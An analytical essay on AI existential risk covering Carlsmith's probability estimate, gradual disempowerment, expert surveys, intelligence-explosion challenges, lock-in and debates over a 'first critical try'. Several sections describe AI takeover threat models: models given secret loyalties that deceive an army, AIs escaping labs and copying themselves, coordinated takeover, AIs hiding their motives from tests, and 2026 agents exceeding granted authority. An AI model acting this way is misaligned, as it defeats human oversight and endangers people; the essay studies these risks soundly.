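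Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has recovered from past collapses of civilisations. She answers that the world is now much more closely connected, and that COVID-19 quickly grew from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. This is a good reason to think that a collapse could be global, but it gives little reason to think that it would be permanent. The pandemic also gives the objection some support, since most economies and supply chains recovered within a few years.

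### Carlsmith's estimate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" (2022), broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand reasonably well what they would gain by having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as science, engineering or persuasion. The probabilities cover only the period up to 2070, and each one in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

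| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They will have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than flawed ones that are still attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
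| 5. This power-seeking will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith added that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

None of these premises requires an intelligence explosion. Ordinary research could produce the systems in the first premise, and the second is about what people want. The third and fourth depend on how well people can control a machine's goals. An explosion would matter most to the fifth, because it would make the machines harder to stop. Someone who is sure there will be no explosion might halve the probability of the fifth premise to 20%, but the total risk would still be about 2.6%, half the original estimate.

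The final estimate is sensitive to small changes. If each of the first five figures is ten percentage points higher, the result is 12%, and if each is ten points lower, it is about 2%. The later premises are also hard to estimate. Judging the fifth requires imagining a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. People there would be much more frightened of AI than they were in 2022, but they would also have shown that they were willing to use dangerous systems. Carlsmith's figures are more useful for locating a disagreement than for settling it, because someone who thinks that 5% is far too high should be able to say which figure they would lower.

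### Would people see it coming and stop it?

All of these routes give people more time than a fast takeoff would. The obvious objection is that people would use that time to notice crimes going unreported, jobs disappearing or machines misbehaving, and to do something about it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, develops this objection against Kasirzadeh and against Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that the feedback in their scenarios is all of the kind that makes things worse, and he thinks it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. If many people expected machines to replace them, they might organise against AI well before it could replace them. Jedlička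 uses the term "social singularity" for the upheaval that such expectations might cause, and he thinks that some of the most serious disruption may come from it, as well as from AI itself.

This is a strong objection to any story in which the public does nothing. But Jedlička argues that conflict creates several possible futures, some of them worse. A government facing mass protests might automate its police sooner. Two countries close to war might give machines control of their weapons because it would be too dangerous for either to react more slowly than the other. Christiano's second story begins with this kind of shock.

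People may also be slow to agree that there is a problem. In relative disempowerment, the economy is growing and most people are better off, so most statistics would count against anyone giving a warning. Krakovna doubted that universities and governments could keep up even with an AI that took months or years to reach or surpass human level.

People can see a fault without being able to fix it. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and occasionally hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and journalists wrote about them. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this put the persona into the training data of later models, and other companies' systems now adopt it after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and AI companies usually adjust their public products to prevent this behaviour, but the adjustments don't remove its cause.

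A fault is hardest to correct when the faulty system is useful. In the 1980s governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Relatively few companies made these chemicals, and industry could find substitutes. Governments have also known about global warming for decades, but they have found it much harder to give up fossil fuels because whole economies run on them. AI that did a large share of a country's work would be hard to give up for the same reason. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative AI risk to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor. People would probably correct many faults along the way, particularly those that annoyed customers, but they would have more trouble with a fault they could remove only by giving up much of their income or letting a rival country get ahead.

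### Which routes would be existential

A catastrophe is existential only if it is permanent, and one test of permanence is whether people could still change course if most of them wanted to. They could not after a successful takeover by hundreds of millions of AI copies, at the end of Christiano's second story, or in the outcome Carlsmith's fifth premise describes. All three outcomes are clearly existential, but without an intelligence explosion, AIs would have a smaller lead over people and would find it harder to bring them about.

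Relative disempowerment is less clearly an existential catastrophe. While people still own property, vote and command the army, they can change course, even if they don't. Kulveit and colleagues think that even a comfortable version would be an enormous loss of potential once people could no longer direct resources towards their own ends. They compare its more extreme form to the lives of industrially farmed cattle, which are fed and housed by systems they don't understand. People who think humanity's potential includes governing itself would count even a comfortable version as an existential catastrophe, though those who care only about how pleasant people's lives are might not object to it.

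The best reason to think disempowerment could be permanent is that machines could replace the workers and soldiers every earlier tyranny depended on. That dependence limited rulers, because soldiers could refuse to shoot and a regime that let its population starve would eventually fall. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as saying that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive moment, "the point where we failed". A slow process could still include such a moment, for example when an army stopped needing human soldiers, though people might not recognise its importance at the time.

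The case for permanence is weakest for collapse through accumulating harms. A war that destroyed most of the world's industry would also destroy many of the data centres and factories that AI depends on. The survivors might need centuries to rebuild, but to show that the catastrophe was existential, Kasirzadeh would have to explain why they could never recover.

### What researchers expect

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett (2021) sent a survey to 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among several scenarios, including Bostrom's story of a single superintelligence, each of Christiano's two stories, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The respondents disagreed considerably about which was most likely, and most were very unsure of their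 own answers. So they did not all have an intelligence explosion in mind. Because the question assumed a catastrophe, the answers don't show how likely one is.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys a much broader group, people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. It asks them about the argument for an intelligence explosion that if machines do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave this argument an "about even chance" of being broadly correct, and 54% rated it at least that likely. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a little over half of the 299 people asked did so again. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026),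 based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, also found that they were divided.

A separate question asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it in the 2023 survey, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The newest edition is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The median had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

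This question covers extinction or permanent disempowerment by any route, sudden or slow, so the answers don't show how much of the 10% depends on an explosion. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people how likely such an outcome would be if AI never improved itself explosively, and neither of these two questions does that.

The figures have other weaknesses. AI Impacts sent invitations for its latest survey to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10%. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences that AI Impacts drew on. The results can depend heavily on who answers. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the median answer was around 50%.

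Survey answers can also depend on wording. In the latest survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. Answers about extinction seem less sensitive to wording, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four wordings got similar answers in 2023. They could still be wrong, because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, AI experts have no verifiable record of predicting general AI. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't obviously help someone predict whether a state would still listen to citizens it no longer needed.

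Researchers seem to worry more about the early stages of the slow routes than about a machine takeover. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% thought the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% thought so of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and only 46% thought so of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. The two results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something else.

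A panel of 272 experts organised by MIT considered the smaller harms. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But the panel counted anything that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and humanity has recovered from many events of that size. The panel's answers make the first half of Kasirzadeh's scenario more believable, but they aren't evidence that such harms would add up to an irreversible collapse.

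## What an intelligence explosion would endanger even if AI were aligned

An intelligence explosion could bring disaster even if every machine did exactly what its operators wanted. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that solving alignment would still leave people with many hard decisions and very little time to make them. They argue against the common view that everything depends on alignment, in which people either fail to align superintelligence and lose control of the future, or succeed and use it to solve all their other problems.

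### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. Astronauts land on the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

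Compressing a century of progress into a decade would be dangerous because some things wouldn't speed up. If people's thoughts and conversations sped up too, only the dates would change. Otherwise, it would be as if the century took its normal length but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. The American drug regulator, for example, has to give 15 days' notice of its advisory meetings, and at ten times the pace, five months' worth of progress would happen in that time. Calvin Coolidge's full term as president ran from March 1925 to March 1929. In the compressed century, it would include the Great Depression, the Second World War, the hydrogen bomb and the Cuban Missile Crisis.

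Real wars and elections would not be compressed like this, because armies and voters move at human speed. A more realistic version would compress only the inventions. The world would then have the nuclear arsenals of 1962 by late 1928, under generals whose experience was of trench warfare, and without the thinking about deterrence that was done in the 1950s. This seems worse than the original version, in which politics at least speeds up along with the weapons.

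### The estimate

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress within a decade is more likely than not once AI can do nearly all the thinking that human researchers do, unless countries agree to slow down. They base this on comparing the research effort that much progress would take with the amount AI could supply.

Because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work, making progress ten times faster would take an estimated 21.5 times as much effort. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so effort would then have to grow by about 40% a year instead of the usual 4%, a further 29-fold increase over ten years. Altogether, research effort would have to rise about 620-fold.

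In 2025 they estimated that AI's research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year. Their conservative scenario assumes only fivefold annual growth for the decade after AI catches up with human researchers, which compounds to about ten-million-fold. Because experiments and laboratory equipment will hold research back, they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, but the scenario's growth is still about a thousand times that. The scenario has no self-improvement loop, so the conclusion could hold even if Eth and Davidson's *r* turned out to be below 1.

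The margin depends heavily on how well researchers can work in parallel. In a model that MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to Phil Trammell, each tenfold increase in researchers adds only a fixed amount of speed, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Ten million times the effort makes progress only about 13 times faster, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear in this model. A century of progress is also an average across fields, so it could come largely from mathematics and computer science, with much less change in medicine or weapons.

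### Dangers other than AI takeover

MacAskill and Moorhouse define a "grand challenge" as a development that could significantly change the value of the future, depending on how people handle it. AI takeover is one, but most of the others could come from AI systems that follow human instructions.

Some of the dangers are new weapons. A drone the size of a large beetle could carry poison or explosives, and one for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. Swarms of these drones are currently much cheaper to build than to defend against. Better defences can be dangerous too. A country with effective missile defences could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, so a country that expected its rival to build them might attack first.

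Another challenge is deciding who owns what in space. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so an industry in space could become far larger than all industry on Earth. A country or company that got there first could dominate the others without attacking them or taking anything they already had. The last major space treaty has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, and diplomats may agree on a new one around 2027. Rules written for a few satellites and asteroid mines could therefore govern most of the resources people will ever use.

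People would also have to decide how to treat digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own. Nobody knows how to identify these systems, and what they say about themselves may not help, because companies have reason to make AI companions act as if they had feelings and to train AI workers to deny having any. If digital minds do matter morally, giving each one a vote would let whichever mind copied itself fastest win elections. Giving them no rights could lead to something like factory farming, in which people breed chickens to grow as fast as possible regardless of the chickens' interests. Alignment doesn't settle these questions, because creating a machine that wants only to serve might be wrong even though the machine would be perfectly aligned.

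In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) worries about the opposite mistake. He charges that utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximise total happiness, imagine a universe filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. His charge doesn't apply to everyone who takes the welfare of digital minds seriously, since someone can think they matter without wanting them to replace people. But it does show that people could ruin the future by caring about machines in the wrong way, as well as by neglecting them.

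### How a small group could seize power

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could make such troops unnecessary to a coup.

A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. Someone inside an AI company could also give its systems a secret loyalty, so that they appeared to serve every customer but would side with him when it mattered. If those systems then trained the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on. A few people might also have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. An intelligence explosion would make this last danger much worse by magnifying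 a small lead.

Suppose the head of a leading company automates its research, leaving few employees to notice what he is doing. He has the company's AI put a hidden loyalty to himself into a model that the army then buys to control its drones. For several years the drones follow the army's orders. Once the army can no longer fight without them, he orders them to occupy the capital. The drones have deceived the army, but they have carried out the plan of the person who secretly controls them.

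Making AI reliably obey its operator makes an AI takeover less likely but could make a human one easier. Someone planning a coup with unreliable AI has to worry that it will disobey or turn on him, and good alignment methods would remove that worry. They could also make an AI that is secretly loyal to him more dependable. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the danger of a human takeover probably comes before that of an AI takeover, because AI can seize power more easily with the help of people who already have some.

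An AI that refuses to help with a coup is still aligned if its makers intended it to refuse. But they would have to decide in advance what it should do if, for example, an American president gave an order that might violate the Constitution, and how sure it should be before refusing. They would also need a way to prove that nobody had secretly trained it to make an exception.

People already disagree about who should make these decisions. According to the Hindustan Times article *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, the Trump administration has feuded with Anthropic over the company's refusal to allow some military uses of its models. A company that can refuse might stop a government from abusing power, but it also gains influence over how an elected government uses force.

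A human coup that relies on AI could also lead to an AI takeover. People who gave machines control of the weapons would find it hard to have other people supervise the machines. If some of the machines were misaligned after all, the coup would give them a good opportunity to take power for themselves.

### Lock-in

Past dictatorships usually ended because the dictator died, his supporters turned against him or another country defeated him. AI could make all of these less likely. A regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, so its supporters would never change their minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to scriptures and constitutions, which help institutions survive because people can copy a text exactly for centuries. With AI, a regime could also copy the enforcers of the text. A world government would have no foreign enemies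 to defeat it.

In "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In" (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions run by AI could pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Such a regime would differ from an ordinary tyranny in how likely it is to fall in any given year. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years, while one with a 1 in 100,000 chance has about a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

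Lock-in can be an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, because Ord defines existential catastrophe in terms of humanity's potential. Suppose the governments of 1800 had been able to fix their laws and values permanently. Slavery would still be legal in much of the world, and women would still be unable to vote. Many people in 1800 would not have noticed a catastrophe, because their lives would have gone on as before, but humanity would have lost every moral improvement that came later. People today could make a similar mistake, even with good intentions, if they locked in values that their descendants would have come to reject.

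MacAskill and Moorhouse include some cases that Ord's definition might leave out. One is a world dictatorship that a revolution could in principle overthrow but almost certainly wouldn't. Humanity would keep its potential but lose most of the value it could expect from the future. Another is a smaller permanent loss, such as a regime seizing 1% of all resources forever. Their approach seems better for deciding what to work on, because a tiny chance of escape shouldn't make a near-permanent dictatorship much less worrying.

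Lock-in may be harder to achieve during an intelligence explosion than after one. New technology has often overturned established powers, and an explosion would produce a great deal of it. But the same technology could favour whoever already controls it, and once progress slowed, fewer surprises would threaten their position.

Some protections against other dangers could also make lock-in easier. Surveillance that catches a terrorist building a bioweapon could also catch dissidents. Putting all advanced AI development into one project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also give whoever controls that project a lot of power.

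### Leaving the problems to superintelligence

Many of these challenges would arise only after superintelligence existed, and an aligned superintelligence would presumably be better than people at solving them. That might be a reason to work on alignment now and leave the rest for later. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. For example, if AI will soon discover drugs much faster than people can, people have less reason to look for them themselves now.

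Other problems would arise before superintelligence could help solve them. A small group could seize power with AI well below superintelligence, and would then control any superintelligence that came later. Some solutions, such as negotiating a treaty or training experienced officials, would also take years however good AI's advice was. Leaders may not listen to that advice either. Governments can already consult impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for their loyalty.

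Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each fear losing a race to superintelligence. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, because the first 20% would matter much more than the rest. They could agree now that the winner will share. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to make that agreement, and an AI aligned with the winner wouldn't necessarily give it a reason.

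It therefore makes more sense to postpone problems of knowledge than problems of power. A superintelligence might work out which machines are conscious, for example. But if it served a dictator, it would help him stay in power rather than persuade him to hold elections.

### Whether takeover outweighs everything else

Some people who fear AI takeover think it matters far more than the other challenges. Nobody has shown that people can align a superintelligence. On this view, an unaligned one would take control, and human coups and property rights in space would no longer matter. The priority is therefore to stop anyone from building superintelligence, at least until people know how to do it safely.

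The strength of this argument depends on the probability of takeover. If superintelligence has a 90% chance of taking over, the other challenges that follow its arrival matter in only one future in ten, and it makes sense to concentrate almost entirely on preventing takeover. If the chance is 10%, they matter in nine futures out of ten. Takeover could still be the most important single problem, but other work might do more good if fewer people were doing it or it were more likely to succeed. The argument also doesn't apply to a coup that happens before superintelligence arrives.

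Slowing AI down would reduce both kinds of danger, but some other proposals would reduce one while increasing the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting an intelligence explosion earlier might be useful. If researchers found the easier software improvements sooner, AI would have fewer left to find in a sudden rush, and institutions would have more time to adapt. Someone who thinks takeover is the likely result would consider this reckless, since nobody knows how close AI is to starting an explosion.

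### Have longtermists moved on from extinction?

Some longtermists have noticed that people trying to protect the very long-term future now talk much more about extreme concentrations of power, which humanity could survive. Ten years ago, they talked mostly about events that could kill everyone.

Part of the explanation may be that their view of AI has changed. Language models understand ordinary human requests better than many people expected, which makes it seem less likely that AI will pursue completely alien goals. AI has also improved quickly but not overnight, which may give ambitious people time to see how useful it would be to control superintelligence without giving governments enough time to stop them. Some longtermists also trust the American government less than they used to. But social pressures could have caused part of the change. Many people who don't care about the distant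 future still fear dictatorship, so it is easier to build a coalition against it.

The main longtermist reason to keep focusing on extinction is that it is permanent. People have often tried to shape the distant future and failed because later events wiped out their influence. Someone who prevents a dictatorship today, for example, can't be sure that another won't arise in a century. Preventing extinction seems more likely to have lasting effects, although humanity could still die out from something else a few decades later.

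MacAskill disagrees. He sees a less than 1% chance that some event by 2100 will permanently stop life from Earth from spreading to the stars. Even if AI took over, he expects that it would spread into space and that humans would probably survive. If a plague killed everyone, another intelligent species would probably evolve. But he thinks it is more likely than not that some event by 2100 will significantly affect how good the long-term future is. On this view, AI takeover and human dictatorship both matter mainly because they affect who guides the future. This is less reassuring to someone who values human survival for its own sake, because for them a universe full of machines would not make up for the loss of humanity.

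The evidence for a general shift is weak. In a survey that MacAskill ran at a summit on existential security, AI-enabled concentration of human power ranked first among nine priorities, with misaligned power-seeking AI second. Only 16 people answered, and they may not have been typical even of attendees. MacAskill also guessed that effective altruists and AI safety researchers were still putting ten to a hundred times more money and work into AI safety than into preventing AI-enabled concentrations of power. According to Hindustan Times, many effective altruists still think the urgent task is to stop AI from wiping out humanity.

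## Why the danger is placed before the Singularity

People who think the urgent task is to stop AI from wiping out humanity usually expect a dangerous period first and then, if humanity survives it, the transformed world that the Singularitarians hoped for. But "the danger comes before the Singularity" could mean that the deadline for safety work falls before the Singularity, that some hazards appear before it, or that the catastrophe itself happens before it. People often argue for one of these claims and then rely on another.

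### Deadlines, hazards and catastrophes

The deadline claim is that people have to know how to align AI before an intelligence explosion starts, or at least before any AI could overpower humanity. The harm may come much later. In Bostrom's story of the treacherous turn, for example, people make the fatal mistake when they trust the AI and let it out, but it attacks them later, once it is far more capable than they are.

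The claim about hazards is easier to support, because people can already observe some of them. Criminals can misuse AI, companies can cut corners to beat each other, and weak misaligned systems can do damage. These hazards might all be much smaller than the danger from superintelligence, but they could change how people prepare for it. Early accidents might frighten governments into caution, or a race might leave them less time to prepare. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, lists three questions the book leaves open: what will happen before the first superhuman AI, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity.

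The claim about the catastrophe is that humanity would lose its future before any intelligence explosion. This could happen through Kasirzadeh's cascade of smaller harms, or through a permanent dictatorship set up with AI well below superintelligence. But the slow routes take years or decades, so the sooner someone expects an explosion, the less they should expect a slow catastrophe to come first.

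Ord dates a catastrophe from the point of no return. By that rule, missing the deadline and suffering the catastrophe are almost the same event, which may be one reason people confuse the two claims.

### The argument for a deadline

The argument that alignment has to come first goes roughly like this:

1. Once AI can overpower humanity, people will find it very hard to reverse the change.
2. The goals AI has when the change begins will largely determine how it ends.
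3. If those goals are bad enough, nobody will be left to try again.
4. So people have to get the goals right before the change begins.

In 2022 Yudkowsky said that people have to align AI on the "first critical try", meaning the first time anyone runs an AI capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. One of his examples is a system that can design microscopic machines and pay somebody to mix the ingredients. Another is a system that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Only the second example involves AI improving AI, so the deadline for aligning AI could come well before an intelligence explosion, or without one.

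Yudkowsky would have counted it as a success if an AI did one sufficiently important piece of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought researchers could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and could start again after every failure, as scientists usually can. But he expected them to have little time and only one try. He thought that about two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, so the leader couldn't remove the danger by holding back.

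The 2025 book makes the same point by comparing the time before AI can kill everyone with the time after. Adler quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as calling the gap between the two the "greatest and most central difficulty" in aligning superintelligence. In the earlier period, an AI also can't stop people from changing its goals. Researchers have to test during that period, but they need the results to hold for an AI that can do both.

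MIRI (2017) described a similar order in a fundraising post, reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. Nobody yet knows what the best future would be like, so humanity would need a stable period to work that out without hurrying. Such a period can't exist while somebody might destroy the world next year, so people first have to end what MIRI called the "acute risk period". MIRI thought this would take some new technology and that the most likely way to get it soon enough was to have AI develop it. Developers would therefore need an aligned AI with only the abilities required for that job.

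This plan requires solving less of the alignment problem by the deadline, because MIRI left the full problem of aligning AI that acts entirely on its own to the stable period. But the smaller task might not be much easier. Yudkowsky later argued that an AI weak enough to be harmless would also be too weak to stop other people from building a dangerous one. If he is right, ending the acute risk period itself requires a critical try. MIRI said that if things went well, its plan would be the most likely explanation, but it did not predict that they would go well.

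### Whether there would be one critical try

The claim that people couldn't reverse the change depends on how much power AI has. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) ties the critical try to the first moment when AI could take over if it tried. People are safe before then because any attempt would fail, but afterwards they are safe only as long as AI doesn't make one.

Carlsmith thinks people should aim never to let a single AI become too powerful for the rest of the world to stop. They could do this by spreading power widely and continuing to improve their defences. If they succeeded, there would be no critical try of the usual kind. An intelligence explosion would make success much harder, since one system might get too far ahead.

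Defending well against a superintelligent hacker might require another superintelligence, and so might supervising a superintelligent assistant well. None of these systems could take over alone, but together they might control most of what could resist them. The first moment when they could coordinate a takeover would then be a critical try too. People might delay that moment by preventing the systems from communicating secretly, or by relying more on defences without goals of their own, such as software whose properties humans can check.

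Several AIs could also disempower people without coordinating. Suppose one escapes from a laboratory and starts copying itself, and another does so in a different country six months later. People might deal with the first before the second escapes. But if a war breaks out, many systems might have a good opportunity in the same week. Cutting off their communications wouldn't prevent this, so Carlsmith thinks an uncoordinated takeover is harder to avoid than a coordinated one.

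The deadline for preparation is less definite than "first critical try" implies, because there may be several thresholds and people may not know when they cross one. If they pass the first safely, somebody may then build a more powerful system and create another. This is a reason to prepare early, but it counts against treating the start of an intelligence explosion as the exact deadline.

Even without a takeover, a change can be hard to reverse. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes the arrival of general AI as a key moment at which power or values could become effectively permanent. If so, some decisions have to be made by then, even if everybody survives.

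The claim about starting goals is harder to assess. An AI usually has reason to keep its goals and pass them on to its successors, but it may not know how, and ordinary training can change them by accident. So good starting goals may be necessary but not enough. Bad ones might not be fatal if the AI still lets people correct it. The deadline is strictest if the AI can already protect its goals and resists correction.

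### How much people can learn beforehand

Most critics accept that people can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone, but they think people can learn a great deal before that. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2026 restatement of his case, *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, one reader quoted Christiano, who had accused Yudkowsky of confusing the claim that people have to succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything from earlier experiments. Sam Marks, another AI researcher, had pointed out that systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it.

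Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had never denied that people would learn something, and that the issue was whether they would learn enough. France learned a lot from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its border with Germany. The German army went around the main forts in 1940, and France fell before it could try anything else. Another reader noted that Germany also had only one attempt, and its plan worked. Having only one attempt makes mistakes more serious, but it isn't evidence of how likely they are.

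Carlsmith makes a similar point with a bottle of water. The first sip is a critical try, since anyone who drinks poison won't learn from the mistake, but few people worry about it because the water is very unlikely to be poisoned. People have also succeeded at hard things on the first attempt. Engineers landed astronauts on the Moon after practising in safer situations that were similar enough to teach them what they needed to know.

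Alignment researchers may not be able to practise in the same way. Carlsmith thinks an important reason for doubt is that AIs might actively work against attempts to discover their motives, whereas a rocket doesn't behave better during a test to get permission to launch. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that the less a try resembles all the earlier ones combined, the more it counts as a first try. By this measure, a superintelligence that resembled its predecessors would be less of a first try than one that suddenly acquired new abilities.

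On several occasions in 2026, AI agents exceeded the authority people had given them. These incidents show that systems can misbehave while people can still stop them and study what went wrong, as Christiano and Marks expected. They also support the claim that some hazards come before the Singularity. They don't show that the agents were trying to take over, or that corrections that work on them would work on a system that could defeat humanity. Both sides can therefore cite the incidents and still disagree about how far the lessons apply to such a system.

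Knowing about a danger isn't always enough to prevent a disaster. According to one of Yudkowsky's readers, at least two people had worked out before the Chernobyl accident how that type of reactor could explode, and had described it in classified reports. The technical solution seemed too expensive, so the manuals told operators to avoid the dangerous conditions. But the control system didn't display the value the operators needed to watch, and they had to get it from a computer in another building. An AI company could similarly know about a serious fault and decide that removing it costs too much.

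Another reader distinguished a critical try from a time limit. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth. If people can send a mission, see how far it pushes the asteroid and then send a better one, they have a time limit but several tries. If their only defence is a shield close to Earth, they won't learn whether it works until the asteroid arrives, however early they build it. Extra time solves the first problem, but it helps with the shield only if people can use that time to test it another way. Someone who thinks alignment is like the shield should therefore be less reassured by a slow takeoff than someone who thinks it is like the missions.

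### The precipice

Ord calls the present dangerous period "the Precipice", which he says began with the first atomic bomb test in 1945. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. His period is much broader than MIRI's acute risk period because it includes dangers such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The Precipice ends either in catastrophe or when humanity reduces the risk to a low level and keeps it there.

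An older name for this period of danger, the "time of perils", comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. He imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science and suddenly gaining enormous power. Some limit what they do with it and pass through safely, while others destroy themselves. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* examines the time of perils hypothesis as part of a series on whether someone who wants to do the most expected good should prioritise existential risk above everything else. The answer depends heavily on whether the danger ends.

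Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows why, using a model that he takes from Ord and Adamczewski. Let *v* be the value of one century of human existence, and suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

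With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4*v*, the value of four centuries, but with a risk of 0.1% it is worth 999*v*.

Suppose people cut this century's risk from 20% to 18% and leave the risk in every later century unchanged. This raises the chance of surviving this century by two percentage points. Surviving it is worth 5*v*, which is *v* for the century itself and 4*v* for the future after it. The gain is 0.02 × 5*v* = 0.1*v*, or ten years' worth of human existence. That is surprisingly little for an action that might save the species. The gain is small because anyone the action saves still faces a 20% risk in every later century.

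But if the risk falls to 0.1% after this century, surviving is worth *v* + 999*v* = 1,000*v*. The same cut from 20% to 18% gains 0.02 × 1,000*v* = 20*v*, which is two hundred times as much.

The gain also depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. The table below assumes a 20% risk in each century of that period and a 10% cut in this century's risk. Its first column follows from Thorstad's formula, and the others come from his later paper, *High risk, low reward*.

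| Risk per century afterwards | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* |

Thorstad compares this to someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend but can expect a long, happy life if she survives. She should try hard to stay alive. But if she faces the same odds every day for a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

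High estimates of risk can therefore weaken the longtermist case for reducing it. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05*v* if risk stays constant at 20%, but 0.5*v* if it stays constant at 2%. Anyone who thinks both that the danger is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value has to explain why the danger will soon fall.

### Why Thorstad doubts the fall

People usually say that risk is high now because technology has given humanity new ways to destroy itself. Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. He examines three arguments that it will fall, including one about wisdom and one about economics, and thinks none of them is strong enough.

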